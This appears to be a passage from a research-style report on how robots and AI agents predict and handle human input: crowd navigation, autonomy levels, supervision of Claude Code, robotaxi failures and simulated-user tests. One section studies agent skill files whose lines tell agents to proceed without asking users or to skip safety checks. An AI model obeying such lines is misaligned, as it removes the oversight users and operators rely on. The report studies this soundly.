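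The robot rejects any point on its route where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. It treats the highest probability at any single moment as the risk of the whole route, which Fisac and colleagues admit is optimistic. If the probability is 0.8% at each of three moments, the robot accepts the route, although the total could be as high as 2.4%. They rely on constant replanning to correct this. The safety guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

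To test the method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. For comparison, they also ran a robot with β fixed at 0.05, which had almost no confidence in its model, and one with β fixed at 10, which had a great deal. There were three situations:

- **The model was complete.** People walked straight to a goal that the robot knew. All three robots kept similar distances from them, and the method cost nothing in safety or speed.
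- **There was an obstacle missing from the model.** People walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The robot that adjusted its confidence almost always kept a safe distance, while both of the others came closer. It also reached its destination sooner.
- **There was a goal missing from the model.** People walked to two known goals and then back to the start, which the robot didn't know was a goal. All three robots kept similar distances, but the one that adjusted its confidence was several seconds faster.

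Surprisingly, the robot with little confidence came too close to people avoiding the spill, although one might expect constant uncertainty to at least keep it safe. This suggests that raising the uncertainty everywhere does not work as well as raising it when the model fails.

This is fairly good evidence that the method reacts to gaps in a model, but it doesn't show much about how people and robots affect each other. The walks were recordings, so nobody could step aside for the quadcopter or stop to look at it. There was never more than one person in the room. The two fixed values were also extremes, and a sensible value in between might have done nearly as well. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration.

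### The freezing robot problem

The quadcopter's model assumes that people ignore the robot. In a crowd, this assumption can stop a robot completely. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which a crowd becomes so complicated that the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe.

Growing uncertainty is the obvious explanation. Suppose a robot expects each pedestrian to keep walking at the same velocity, but could be wrong by up to half a metre per second in any direction. After one second, each pedestrian could be up to half a metre from the predicted position, and after four seconds up to two metres. In a dense crowd, the areas where pedestrians might be soon overlap and no clear path remains. Several research groups therefore tried to improve the forecasts for individual pedestrians or to limit the uncertainty in those forecasts.

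This helps in sparse crowds, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that uncertainty isn't the main cause. If people were walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it would find no gap even if it predicted exactly where each of them would go if it weren't there. It would have to stop or go all the way around. People in the same position get through because the others make room. In one run in a cafeteria, a robot that didn't account for this hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the argument but relies on the earlier work for it.

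A frozen robot's forecasts may all be correct, so a monitor that only compares forecasts with what pedestrians did would detect no problem. To detect the freeze, it would also have to check whether the robot was making progress toward its destination.

The solution is to forecast the paths of the robot and the pedestrians together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, first estimate how likely each path is for each individual. They then multiply these probabilities together and, for every pair of individuals at every moment, multiply by

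1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets how strictly the rule applies. With α = 1 and 2h² = 0.5, and distances in metres, the factor is 0 when two individuals are in the same place, 0.63 when they are half a metre apart and 0.98 at two metres. Combinations of paths that lead to a collision therefore become very unlikely. The ones that remain include some in which two pedestrians each move over a little and the robot passes between them. The robot picks the most likely combination, takes its own first step and repeats the calculation with new observations.

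Trautman and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to cross six metres of floor among 5 to 30 people. At first almost nobody noticed the robot when the cafeteria was crowded, so they gave it a torso-sized body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They completed 488 runs with several planners over about three months. Their best planner also used data on where people tended to linger there, such as the food stations. The planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best one, and more than twice as often as a simpler cooperative version. At nearly one person per square metre, the best planner performed about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A widely used type of planner that only reacts to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

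This is much stronger evidence about interaction than replayed walks, because the people could respond to the robot. However, an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot for safety, and Trautman and colleagues think this probably influenced the crowd. Signs at the doors also warned people about the robot. The researchers attempted around 800 runs but completed only 488, and if some planners failed to finish more often than others, the comparison could be biased. The data on where people linger came from the same cafeteria, so the best planner might do worse elsewhere.

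Joint forecasts also take a lot of computation. In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, Trautman (2017) finds that one common way of planning needs on the order of 2^(2nT) samples to cover the possibilities for n people over T steps. For five people, that is about a million samples for two steps and a billion for three. Treating everyone as independent avoids this computation, but Trautman warns that it makes robots either too cautious or too aggressive.

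A robot may be able to avoid freezing without expecting people to cooperate. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians are going, identifies the zone where the robot would freeze or get in people's way, and steers it around that zone. The paper reports over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in challenging scenarios. Avoiding the zone only works if the robot has somewhere else to go, so the method seems less useful where the crowd fills the whole passage.

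### When a wrong model matters more than random variation

Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is, but not whether it is right. To check that, one can record the probability p that the model gave to what the person did, calculate −log₂ p, and average this over many actions. The result is the average surprisal, also in bits, which will be close to the entropy if the model is right.

Suppose customers have a β of 1 but the model uses 3. The model implies 0.30 bits of uncertainty, but its average surprise is 1.91 bits. The correct model would average 1.20 bits, so the wrong β adds 0.71. The opposite mistake, using 1 when the true value is 3, adds only 0.36 bits. In this example, at least, it is better to underestimate how predictable customers are than to overestimate it.

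A mistake about goals can be far worse. Suppose the model uses a β of 3 and assumes that every caller wants a repair, but then a run of callers wants to cancel. These callers are very predictable, since 95% of them refuse to restart the phone. But the model gives a refusal a probability of only 0.2%, and its average surprise is 8.50 bits. Confidence-aware prediction could at most lower β to zero, which would cut this to 1.58 bits. Getting it down to 0.30 would require learning the callers' real goal. Fisac and colleagues' method is therefore useful as a warning and temporary protection, but someone still has to correct the model.

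Whether such an error matters more than random variation also depends on how many people it affects, because random differences between customers partly cancel out and the model's error doesn't. Suppose 66.5% of customers restart their phones when asked but the model predicts 95%. In a single call, the model's error of 28.5 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviation of the random variation, which is about 47 points. The error exceeds the standard deviation by the third call. Over 1,000 calls, the model predicts 950 restarts and about 665 happen, an error of 285, which is 19 times the standard deviation of about 15.

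The same reasoning applies to people walking around the coffee spill, who all depart from the model in the same place for the same reason. More data from that spot would make the model's error clearer but wouldn't average it out. Random variation matters more when a single action can do serious harm. Even if a robot has an exact estimate of how often pedestrians stop suddenly, it can't use it to determine whether the pedestrian in front of it is about to stop.

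*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) aims to calculate these forecasts faster by using hardware acceleration, but a faster forecast isn't necessarily more accurate. The robot experiments described here don't settle how accurate such forecasts are, because their main results are distances, travel times and unsafe runs, which depend on the robot's planner as well as on the forecast. The experiments also cover people crossing a room, not people typing requests to a software agent, so their results shouldn't be applied to the support line.

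A company that runs a support line would do better to measure accuracy on its own calls. It could fit the model to one month of calls and calculate the average surprise on the next month's. It should compare this with the average surprise of a crude forecast that always uses the overall frequency of each action. If the model does no better, its assumptions about goals and values don't improve its predictions. The company should also check, separately for groups such as new customers and people who want to cancel, whether actions that the model gives a 95% probability happen about 95% of the time. Without separate checks, a model that is too confident about one group and not confident enough about another could look accurate overall.

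## Choosing the level of autonomy

A company can also change which human inputs it has to predict by choosing the level of autonomy, which determines what customers decide and when. At higher levels, customers give fewer inputs and give them later, and each input can set off more actions. These inputs also describe goals more than steps.

### One request at three levels

Suppose a father calls customer support and says, "My daughter's phone is costing me a fortune. Make it stop." His daughter is travelling abroad, and her line has a data pack that renews every week. He wants to cancel the pack, but his words could also be a request to turn off roaming or close the line.

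At Level 1, where the customer is the operator, the agent lists the charges and suggests three ways to reduce them. The father picks the data pack, which resolves the ambiguity after one exchange. The agent changes nothing before he chooses.

At Level 4, where the customer is the approver, the agent plans to do all three. It cancels the pack and turns off roaming straight away, because it can undo both, and asks for approval only before closing the line. The father says no, which keeps the line open but doesn't turn roaming back on, so his daughter has no service abroad.

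At Level 5, the agent also closes the line and sends the father a summary. His next input may come a day later, after his daughter has borrowed a phone to ask what happened. By then the company may be unable to restore her number.

The misunderstanding is the same at each level, but before the father can object, the agent has made no wrong changes at Level 1, one at Level 4 and two at Level 5. A more capable agent might notice that the phone is abroad and leave roaming on. That would make such mistakes rarer at every level, but it wouldn't affect how many wrong changes the agent makes after a misunderstanding before somebody can correct it.

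### How people supervise a coding agent

Some of the best evidence on how people's input changes comes from programming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers an agent called Claude Code that edits files and runs commands. By default it asks for approval before each action, but users can approve everything in advance and can interrupt at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Claude. The paper measures work in turns, each of which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

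| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything in advance | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |

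Experienced users both approve more actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. As users gain experience, their input shifts from fixed points before an action to any point during the work.

Approving actions in advance could make human input less unpredictable in total. Suppose a turn has ten actions and a user approves each one with a probability of 95%. Each answer has 0.29 bits of uncertainty, which makes 2.9 bits for the turn. If the user instead approves everything in advance and interrupts 9% of turns, with an interruption equally likely during any of the ten actions, the uncertainty about whether and when it comes is only 0.7 bits. But an interruption may come after nine actions are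 complete, whereas a refusal concerns a single action that hasn't happened yet. The calculation also leaves out the new information that interruptions often bring. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

The growth in turn length was at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Time is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. Still, the increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

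The comparison between new and experienced users also has weaknesses. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred advance approval from the start. Some of the shift may also come from people learning how to change the default setting, and experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Programmers can also test the agent's work by running it, which a father on a support call can't do.

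The agent partly determines when people give input. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Among the other companies' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. The drop makes sense because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

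A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. The average was about eight when users kept most decisions about execution and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

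A novice's prompt typically set off five actions and an expert's 12, but much of this gap seems to come from differences in their work. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up a five-point scale of expertise added 9% more actions. Over four steps that comes to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures. An ambiguous prompt from an expert therefore leads to somewhat more actions before anyone looks at the result. Experts also recovered more often, with 15% of their troubled sessions ending in verified success, compared with 4% for novices. Some of the link between expertise and recovery may be built into the measure, because a model judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user.

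Together, the two studies are good evidence that each human input affects more of what a coding agent does as people give it more autonomy. They don't show whether the agent's behaviour also becomes more varied, because neither counted how many different sequences of actions the prompts led to. The data end in April 2026, so today's longest turns may be well over 45 minutes.

### When the user cannot step in

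Users of Claude Code can interrupt it at any time, but not every agent allows this. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products in their index. They found none for four products that act on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had started. Some business platforms only let users stop all agents at once, so a support company using one would have to cut off every call to stop a single call that was going wrong.

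Six of the business products can run agents that start by themselves when an email arrives or a database entry changes. Whoever sends the email gives the agent input, possibly without knowing it exists, and there may be no user watching. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents up to the end of 2025 and didn't test the products, so some products with no documented stop control may still have one.

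Other people can also take away a user's chance to step in. Many agents load "skills", which are reusable files of instructions for a particular kind of task, such as publishing a new version of a program. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million English-language skills for lines that reduce human control over the agent. Typical lines tell the agent to proceed without asking the user, keep going between tasks or skip a safety check. About 88,000, or one in 17, contained at least one such line.

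Lines that increase human control were 2.7 times as common as lines that reduce it. But around 70% of the lines that reduce control applied in all circumstances, rather than only in specific cases such as automated tests. Lines that reduce control were also more common in skills that can do more damage. Skills that install software or run commands with administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing such a line, compared with other skills that had the same amount of wording about oversight. They didn't have more lines that increase control to offset this.

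A skill's author can have as wide a reach as the manager who rewrites the refund policy. Of the groups of near-identical skills with such lines, 2.4% accounted for half of all the copies. People who edited a copy rarely changed its wording about oversight, so correcting a few widely copied originals could improve many copies, at least future ones.

These figures count skill files. Sanko and Tian didn't observe agents using them, and some are probably never used. A line in a skill can't switch off an approval step that the surrounding software enforces, although it may point the agent to a way around it. In a test, the program that found the lines caught 61% of those that reduce control, and 30% of the lines it flagged were something else. Even so, anyone monitoring an agent should record which instructions it has loaded. Without that record, an agent that skips an approval request because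 it was instructed to could appear to be malfunctioning.

### Robotaxis and the case for full autonomy

A designer might try to avoid the trouble human input causes by removing that input. Driverless taxis are a good test of this idea. The passenger chooses a destination, nobody sits at the wheel, and the car does all the driving within a limited area, which makes it a Level 4 system on SAE International's scale.

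Crash statistics support the idea. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places, leaving out incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer crashes that caused injuries. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the study had data on few miles. Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, show 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company has an interest in the result, but its figure for injury crashes is very close to the institute's.

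The types of crash give some idea of which crashes full autonomy prevents. Waymo's cars had two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had 72 over the same distance. Front-to-rear crashes between vehicles fell by only 48% and make up about half of the remaining injury crashes, so other drivers may now account for much of the risk. But crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, even though they also involve other drivers.

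Driverless cars still depend on people elsewhere. After questioning seven companies, Senator Markey's office described remote staff who give approvals or clarifications when a car encounters a confusing situation. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 strained this arrangement. Nearly a third of the city lost power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of the driving went well, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars held up traffic while they waited.

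In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It also reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Such a delay doesn't count as a crash, so the safety statistics don't include this kind of harm.

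The backlog probably formed because many cars sent requests at once for the same reason. Average demand doesn't explain it. If all 7,000 crossings had taken place in the six hours before the suspension, and every one had led to a request, there would have been about 20 requests a minute. Each of the 70 staff would have received one about every three and a half minutes, although they also had other cities to look after. But if all 829 cars had sent requests within one minute, and each answer took a minute, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes. A company that plans its staffing on the assumption that cars need help independently of one another will underestimate such peaks.

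Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could require releasing particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

Remote staff also make mistakes. In January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, though nobody was hurt.

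It is far from clear that the software would have done better alone. The car had stopped correctly until a person intervened, which is a fair point in favor of full autonomy. But Austin's school district had reported several other incidents of Waymo cars passing school buses, and the company had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update the month before.

People on the road give instructions too, and driverless cars have had trouble following them. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the company as saying it filed two recalls on 19 November 2026. The recalls were for closed freeway lanes and for intersections with "manual traffic control", where someone such as a police officer directs the cars. California had banned Waymo's cars from its freeways earlier that month. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that the incidents behind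 the ban included a car trying to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

Full autonomy seems to prevent most injuries caused by driver error. But the car still receives input from remote staff, police officers and other road users, and there is no longer a driver in it who can explain to a monitor what happened.

### Restricting and clarifying input

A designer can choose a different level of autonomy for each type of action in a product. The support agent could cancel data packs without asking, but only suggest closing a line. For each type, the designer can limit what people may ask for, have the agent ask questions, require confirmation or decide what happens when the input is unclear.

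Restricting the commands people can give prevents some ambiguity. If the father had been made to choose between "cancel data pack", "turn off roaming" and "close line", the agent couldn't have misread him. But callers whose problem isn't on the list will either give up or pick the nearest option, and if they pick one, the log will contain a clear command that doesn't match what they wanted. A designer can also restrict the agent, for example by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which it can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

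Clarifying questions leave people free to say what they like, but they take time. A question is worth asking if

(probability of a misreading) × (cost of acting on it) > cost of asking.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the father wants to keep roaming on, and that wrongly turning it off would cost $30 in lost service and goodwill. The expected loss is $6, so asking is worthwhile if the question takes up 50 cents' worth of everyone's time. If the chance were 2% and the damage $3, the expected loss would be 6 cents, and the agent should turn roaming off without asking.

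This rule depends on the agent estimating well and the person answering correctly. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and the school bus case shows what a wrong answer can do. The agent might get a better answer by describing the consequence in its question, such as "Your daughter is abroad, and her phone won't work there without roaming. Should I still turn it off?" When an answer contradicts what a car's sensors detect, the car could stay where it is and ask a second person. That would have made sense at the school bus but would have lengthened the queue during the power cut.

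Asking for confirmation only before irreversible actions demands little of people's attention. Among the agents that other companies built on Claude, Anthropic classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible. If a support agent had a similar share and asked only about those, customers would have far less reason to approve requests without reading them. The difficulty is deciding which actions count as irreversible. The agent can turn roaming back on within seconds, but the daughter will still have missed the call that came while it was off.

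Software can also do some of the checking. The developer Simon Willison thinks the automatic checks in Claude Code's auto mode are better than constant requests for approval, but points out that they would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

Finally, the designer must decide what the agent does when an input is unclear or missing. For a paid data pack, the safe default is not to charge. If the agent treated a muttered "OK" as no answer, it would avoid the unwanted sale, although some customers who did want the pack would have to repeat themselves. Handing unclear calls to staff is another sensible default as long as only a few callers need it at once, but a network outage could send thousands to the same queue.

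Waymo's cars had a cautious default of this kind, which was to wait for an answer. Waymo set its confirmation rules early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. One car waiting at a dark signal does little harm, but many waiting across a city can block its streets. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a whole region as without power, so that cars there need to ask less often.

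Marking a region replaces many separate answers with one decision that affects every car in the area. A telephone company could similarly issue an outage notice so that its agent stops asking callers to restart their phones. If the notice covers the wrong district, the agent will tell every caller there that the network is down, including those who only need to turn off airplane mode.

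## Testing the system together with people

A rule such as "don't charge without a clear yes" relies on guesses about how customers answer, and testing the agent alone can't check those guesses. Suppose a repair takes five actions on the customer's phone, and customers carry out each one correctly 90% of the time. Even if the agent always asks for the right action, only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of calls will be free of mistakes. The outcome of the rest depends on whether the agent notices the mistake. If the agent operated the phone itself during the test, it would get a perfect score because the test would leave out customers' mistakes.

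That test is still the right one to start with, because it takes few resources and an agent that can't repair a phone by itself is unlikely to manage it by instructing somebody else. The agent can then be tested with a simulated user, which can make thousands of calls overnight, and after that with recruited people, who do things the simulator's designers didn't think of. The last stage is a limited release to real customers, who have their own phones and money at stake.

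### With and without a customer

The telephone test by Barres and colleagues covers the first two stages. It treats the call as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a model in which several players make their own decisions and none of them sees everything. The model has seven parts:

(S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, R, U, M)

S is the set of possible states, each combining the account records, the phone's settings and the history of the call. Aᵢ contains the actions open to player i (the agent or the customer), and Oᵢ contains what that player can observe. M is the set of possible messages. U contains a scenario for the customer to follow and company policy for the agent. T determines how each action changes the state and what the players observe afterwards, and R scores the result. When the customer turns off airplane mode, T updates the phone and the customer sees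 a new status bar, but the agent learns of the change only if the customer sends a message.

Barres and colleagues built the tasks from small problems. Each problem has a function that causes it (for example, switching airplane mode on), the actions that solve it and a check on the final state (the phone has service). They sorted the problems into 15 groups and combined at most one from each group per task, which produced 2,285 tasks. A program confirmed that each solution works and that the task stays unsolved until every step is complete. They then selected 114 of these tasks, each containing two to nine problems, and balanced the selection by type of complaint and number of problems.

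Only the checks on the final state count towards the score, so an agent that restored the service but also sold the customer an unwanted data pack could pass unless a check covered charges.

The agents attempted each task four times. In the normal runs, a simulated customer controlled the phone. In the no-user runs, the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks with a customer and 18 percentage points more without one. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42% with a customer and 25 points more without one.

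This is good evidence that guiding a person was difficult in itself, because the repairs were the same in both conditions. But the drop probably overstates that difficulty a little. The summary told the agent what was wrong and what the customer would accept, which it otherwise had to find out by asking. Mistakes by the simulated customer may also account for a few points of the drop. About half of GPT-4.1's attempts failed even without a customer, so guiding a person was not its only difficulty.

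Each task also came with one of three customers. The easy one is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and confirms every instruction. The hard one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, interrupts with anxious questions and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos. The third has no description. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian, but the customer without a description was about as hard as the librarian, or harder.

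That last result is odd and may be partly due to chance. Barres and colleagues assigned one customer to each task at random, so the three customers brought different problems. With roughly 38 tasks per customer, the random assignment could easily shift the difference between two customers by ten points. Giving every task to every customer would have avoided this.

### Where the scores stand now

The original gap of around 20 points between scores with and without the customer has since closed for the best models on the telephone tasks. By October 2025, *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) listed GPT-5 at 96.7% on these tasks, so removing the customer could add at most 3.3 points. The other systems in its table scored between 27% and 67%. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), an audit of AI tests, gives the telephone tasks only 0.11 for remaining headroom, compared with 0.48 for a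 set of airline tasks.

Those models have mastered one kind of customer, who follows instructions and touches the phone only when asked. In March 2026, Barres and colleagues released a successor, τ³-Bench, with simulated callers who interrupt, lose patience and speak with an accent over a noisy line. Voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks in clean conditions and 26–38% in realistic ones, while the best text agents reached about 85%. Human behaviour still seems to cause trouble, although these figures don't separate the effect of interruptions from that of background noise.

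τ³-Bench also has banking tasks, in which the agent must search 698 documents for the right procedure. Barres reported that the best score rose from 25.5% in March to 37.4% in May 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now has Qwen3.8 Max in first place with 51.3%. These scores reveal little about the customer's effect. At launch, the best model reached only 40% even when it received exactly the documents it needed, so much of the difficulty lay in the work itself.

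### Requests that arrive in pieces

Real customers rarely explain everything at once. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect of this by splitting up 600 complete instructions. In a sum about making snowballs, for example, the user first asks how long it will take, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the speed of melting in separate messages. They ran 15 language models ten times on each instruction in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

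Scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction arrived in pieces. Models given all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score, so the new wording wasn't the reason for the drop. In a smaller experiment with two models, even splitting the instruction into two messages caused the problem. Models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to them. A support agent makes the same mistake if it turns off the travelling daughter's roaming before asking where she is.

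Repeating all the information at the end helped. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93% when it received complete instructions, 59% when it received them in pieces, and 77% when a summary followed the pieces. Nobody on a real call knows which message will be last, but an agent could summarise the request before any step that is hard to undo.

Newer models have improved only modestly. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Laban expects bigger losses with real users, who also change their minds. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points out of 100 on average when questions arrived in pieces. The decline was significant in 28 of the 35 combinations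 tested, but the tasks differ too much to compare its size with the 33% loss.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used follow-up questions from real patients, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This is weaker evidence because patients may ask harder questions as they go on. Laban and Hayashi avoided that problem by keeping the task the same.

### How far to trust a simulated user

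Most of these results depend on a simulated user. Barres and colleagues had people review its conversations and found that it made errors in 8 of 50 telephone tasks (16%), compared with 20 of 50 in the older retail tasks (40%) and 47 of 100 in the airline tasks. The improvement over retail is probably real, although with only 50 telephone tasks the true rate could be from about 8% to 29%. The errors that matter most, those that made the task impossible, occurred in three telephone tasks and six retail tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

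The reviewers checked whether the simulator followed its instructions and whether the conversation seemed natural. A simulator can pass both checks and still behave unlike real customers. In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* noted that direct comparisons with people were scarce, but two substantial ones have appeared since.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 retail and airline tasks, always with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also volunteered more details and complained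 less when something went wrong. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulator to behave more like the participants, it resembled them less overall.

The 63.6% isn't the true rate for real customers either, since the participants were playing a role and had nothing to lose. They also often disagreed with the automatic scoring. Of the conversations the program marked as failures, participants considered 71% successful, and they considered a third of the marked successes failed or only partly successful. Either can be wrong, since a program may reject a good solution and a customer may not realise that a refund went to the wrong card. Tests with people should therefore record both the final state and the customer's opinion.

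Tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent's success with people as well as overestimate it. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks by how often GPT-4o had solved them with a simulated customer. They took three tasks at each level, from none out of five runs to five out of five, so the simulated average was 50% by design. The average with people in the United States was close to that, at 45.2%, but the gap was larger at some levels. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks with no simulated successes, and 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated rate of 60%.

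Part of the first difference probably comes from how the tasks were selected. A task that succeeds 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks had failed only by chance. The shortfall on the moderately difficult tasks is harder to explain this way. Errors in opposite directions had mostly cancelled out in the average.

An agent's score also depends on the choice of simulator. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open language model, tested four agents with three simulators. One agent's retail score rose from 57.0% to 80.7% just because a newer model played the customer. The rankings were steadier, and in the telephone tasks the order of the four agents never changed. It therefore seems reasonable to compare two versions of an agent with the same simulator, but not to use a simulator to predict how many real calls will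 succeed. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and checking whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

### When people can act for themselves

Tests with recruited people also show what users do when they aren't limited to answering questions. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 people worked with an agent in 150 sessions to plan trips, write the related-work section of a research paper, or analyse tables of data. The person and the agent could both edit the shared document or notebook without waiting for a turn.

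Participants took 21–32% of their actions directly in the shared environment, and most of the rest were messages. The share was highest for the research papers, where participants often had expertise and strong preferences. A monitor that recorded only the conversation would have missed these direct actions. The equivalent on the support line would be a customer who tries things on the phone without mentioning them. The simulator in the telephone test isn't allowed to do this.

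People and agents working together produced a better result than an agent working alone in 86% of the trips, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the papers. The participants may have been generous, though, because they were judging work they had helped to produce.

Shao and colleagues also ran the same type of agent with a simulated user, and the simulation underestimated performance. The simulated pairs finished only 74% of the trips within 30 steps, whereas the real pairs finished all of theirs because people made sure the job got done. The retail and airline simulators mostly overestimated performance, so a company can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

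The kinds of failure matched better. Poor communication was the most common problem in both real and simulated sessions (65% and 80%). But failures to account for the limits of the available tools were about twice as common with real people (28% versus 13%). Simulation seems more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how often they will occur.

In a further test, 20 professional travel planners and data analysts tried the agent with and without enforced turn-taking, and 70% preferred working without it. The telephone test doesn't cover this way of working, because it lets only one side act at a time. It can't show, for example, what happens when a customer restarts the phone while the agent is resetting the line.

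### Separating the user's share of the variation

When some calls succeed and others fail, a company needs to know how much of the variation comes from the customers. Suppose there are four equally common types of customer, whose calls succeed at rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.65. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a single outcome is

0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

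The part due to differences between the types is the average squared distance of their rates from 0.65:

(0.25² + 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.35²) / 4 = 0.0525.

Differences between customer types therefore explain about 23% of the variance in outcomes (0.0525/0.2275). The remaining 0.175 is variation among calls from customers of the same type.

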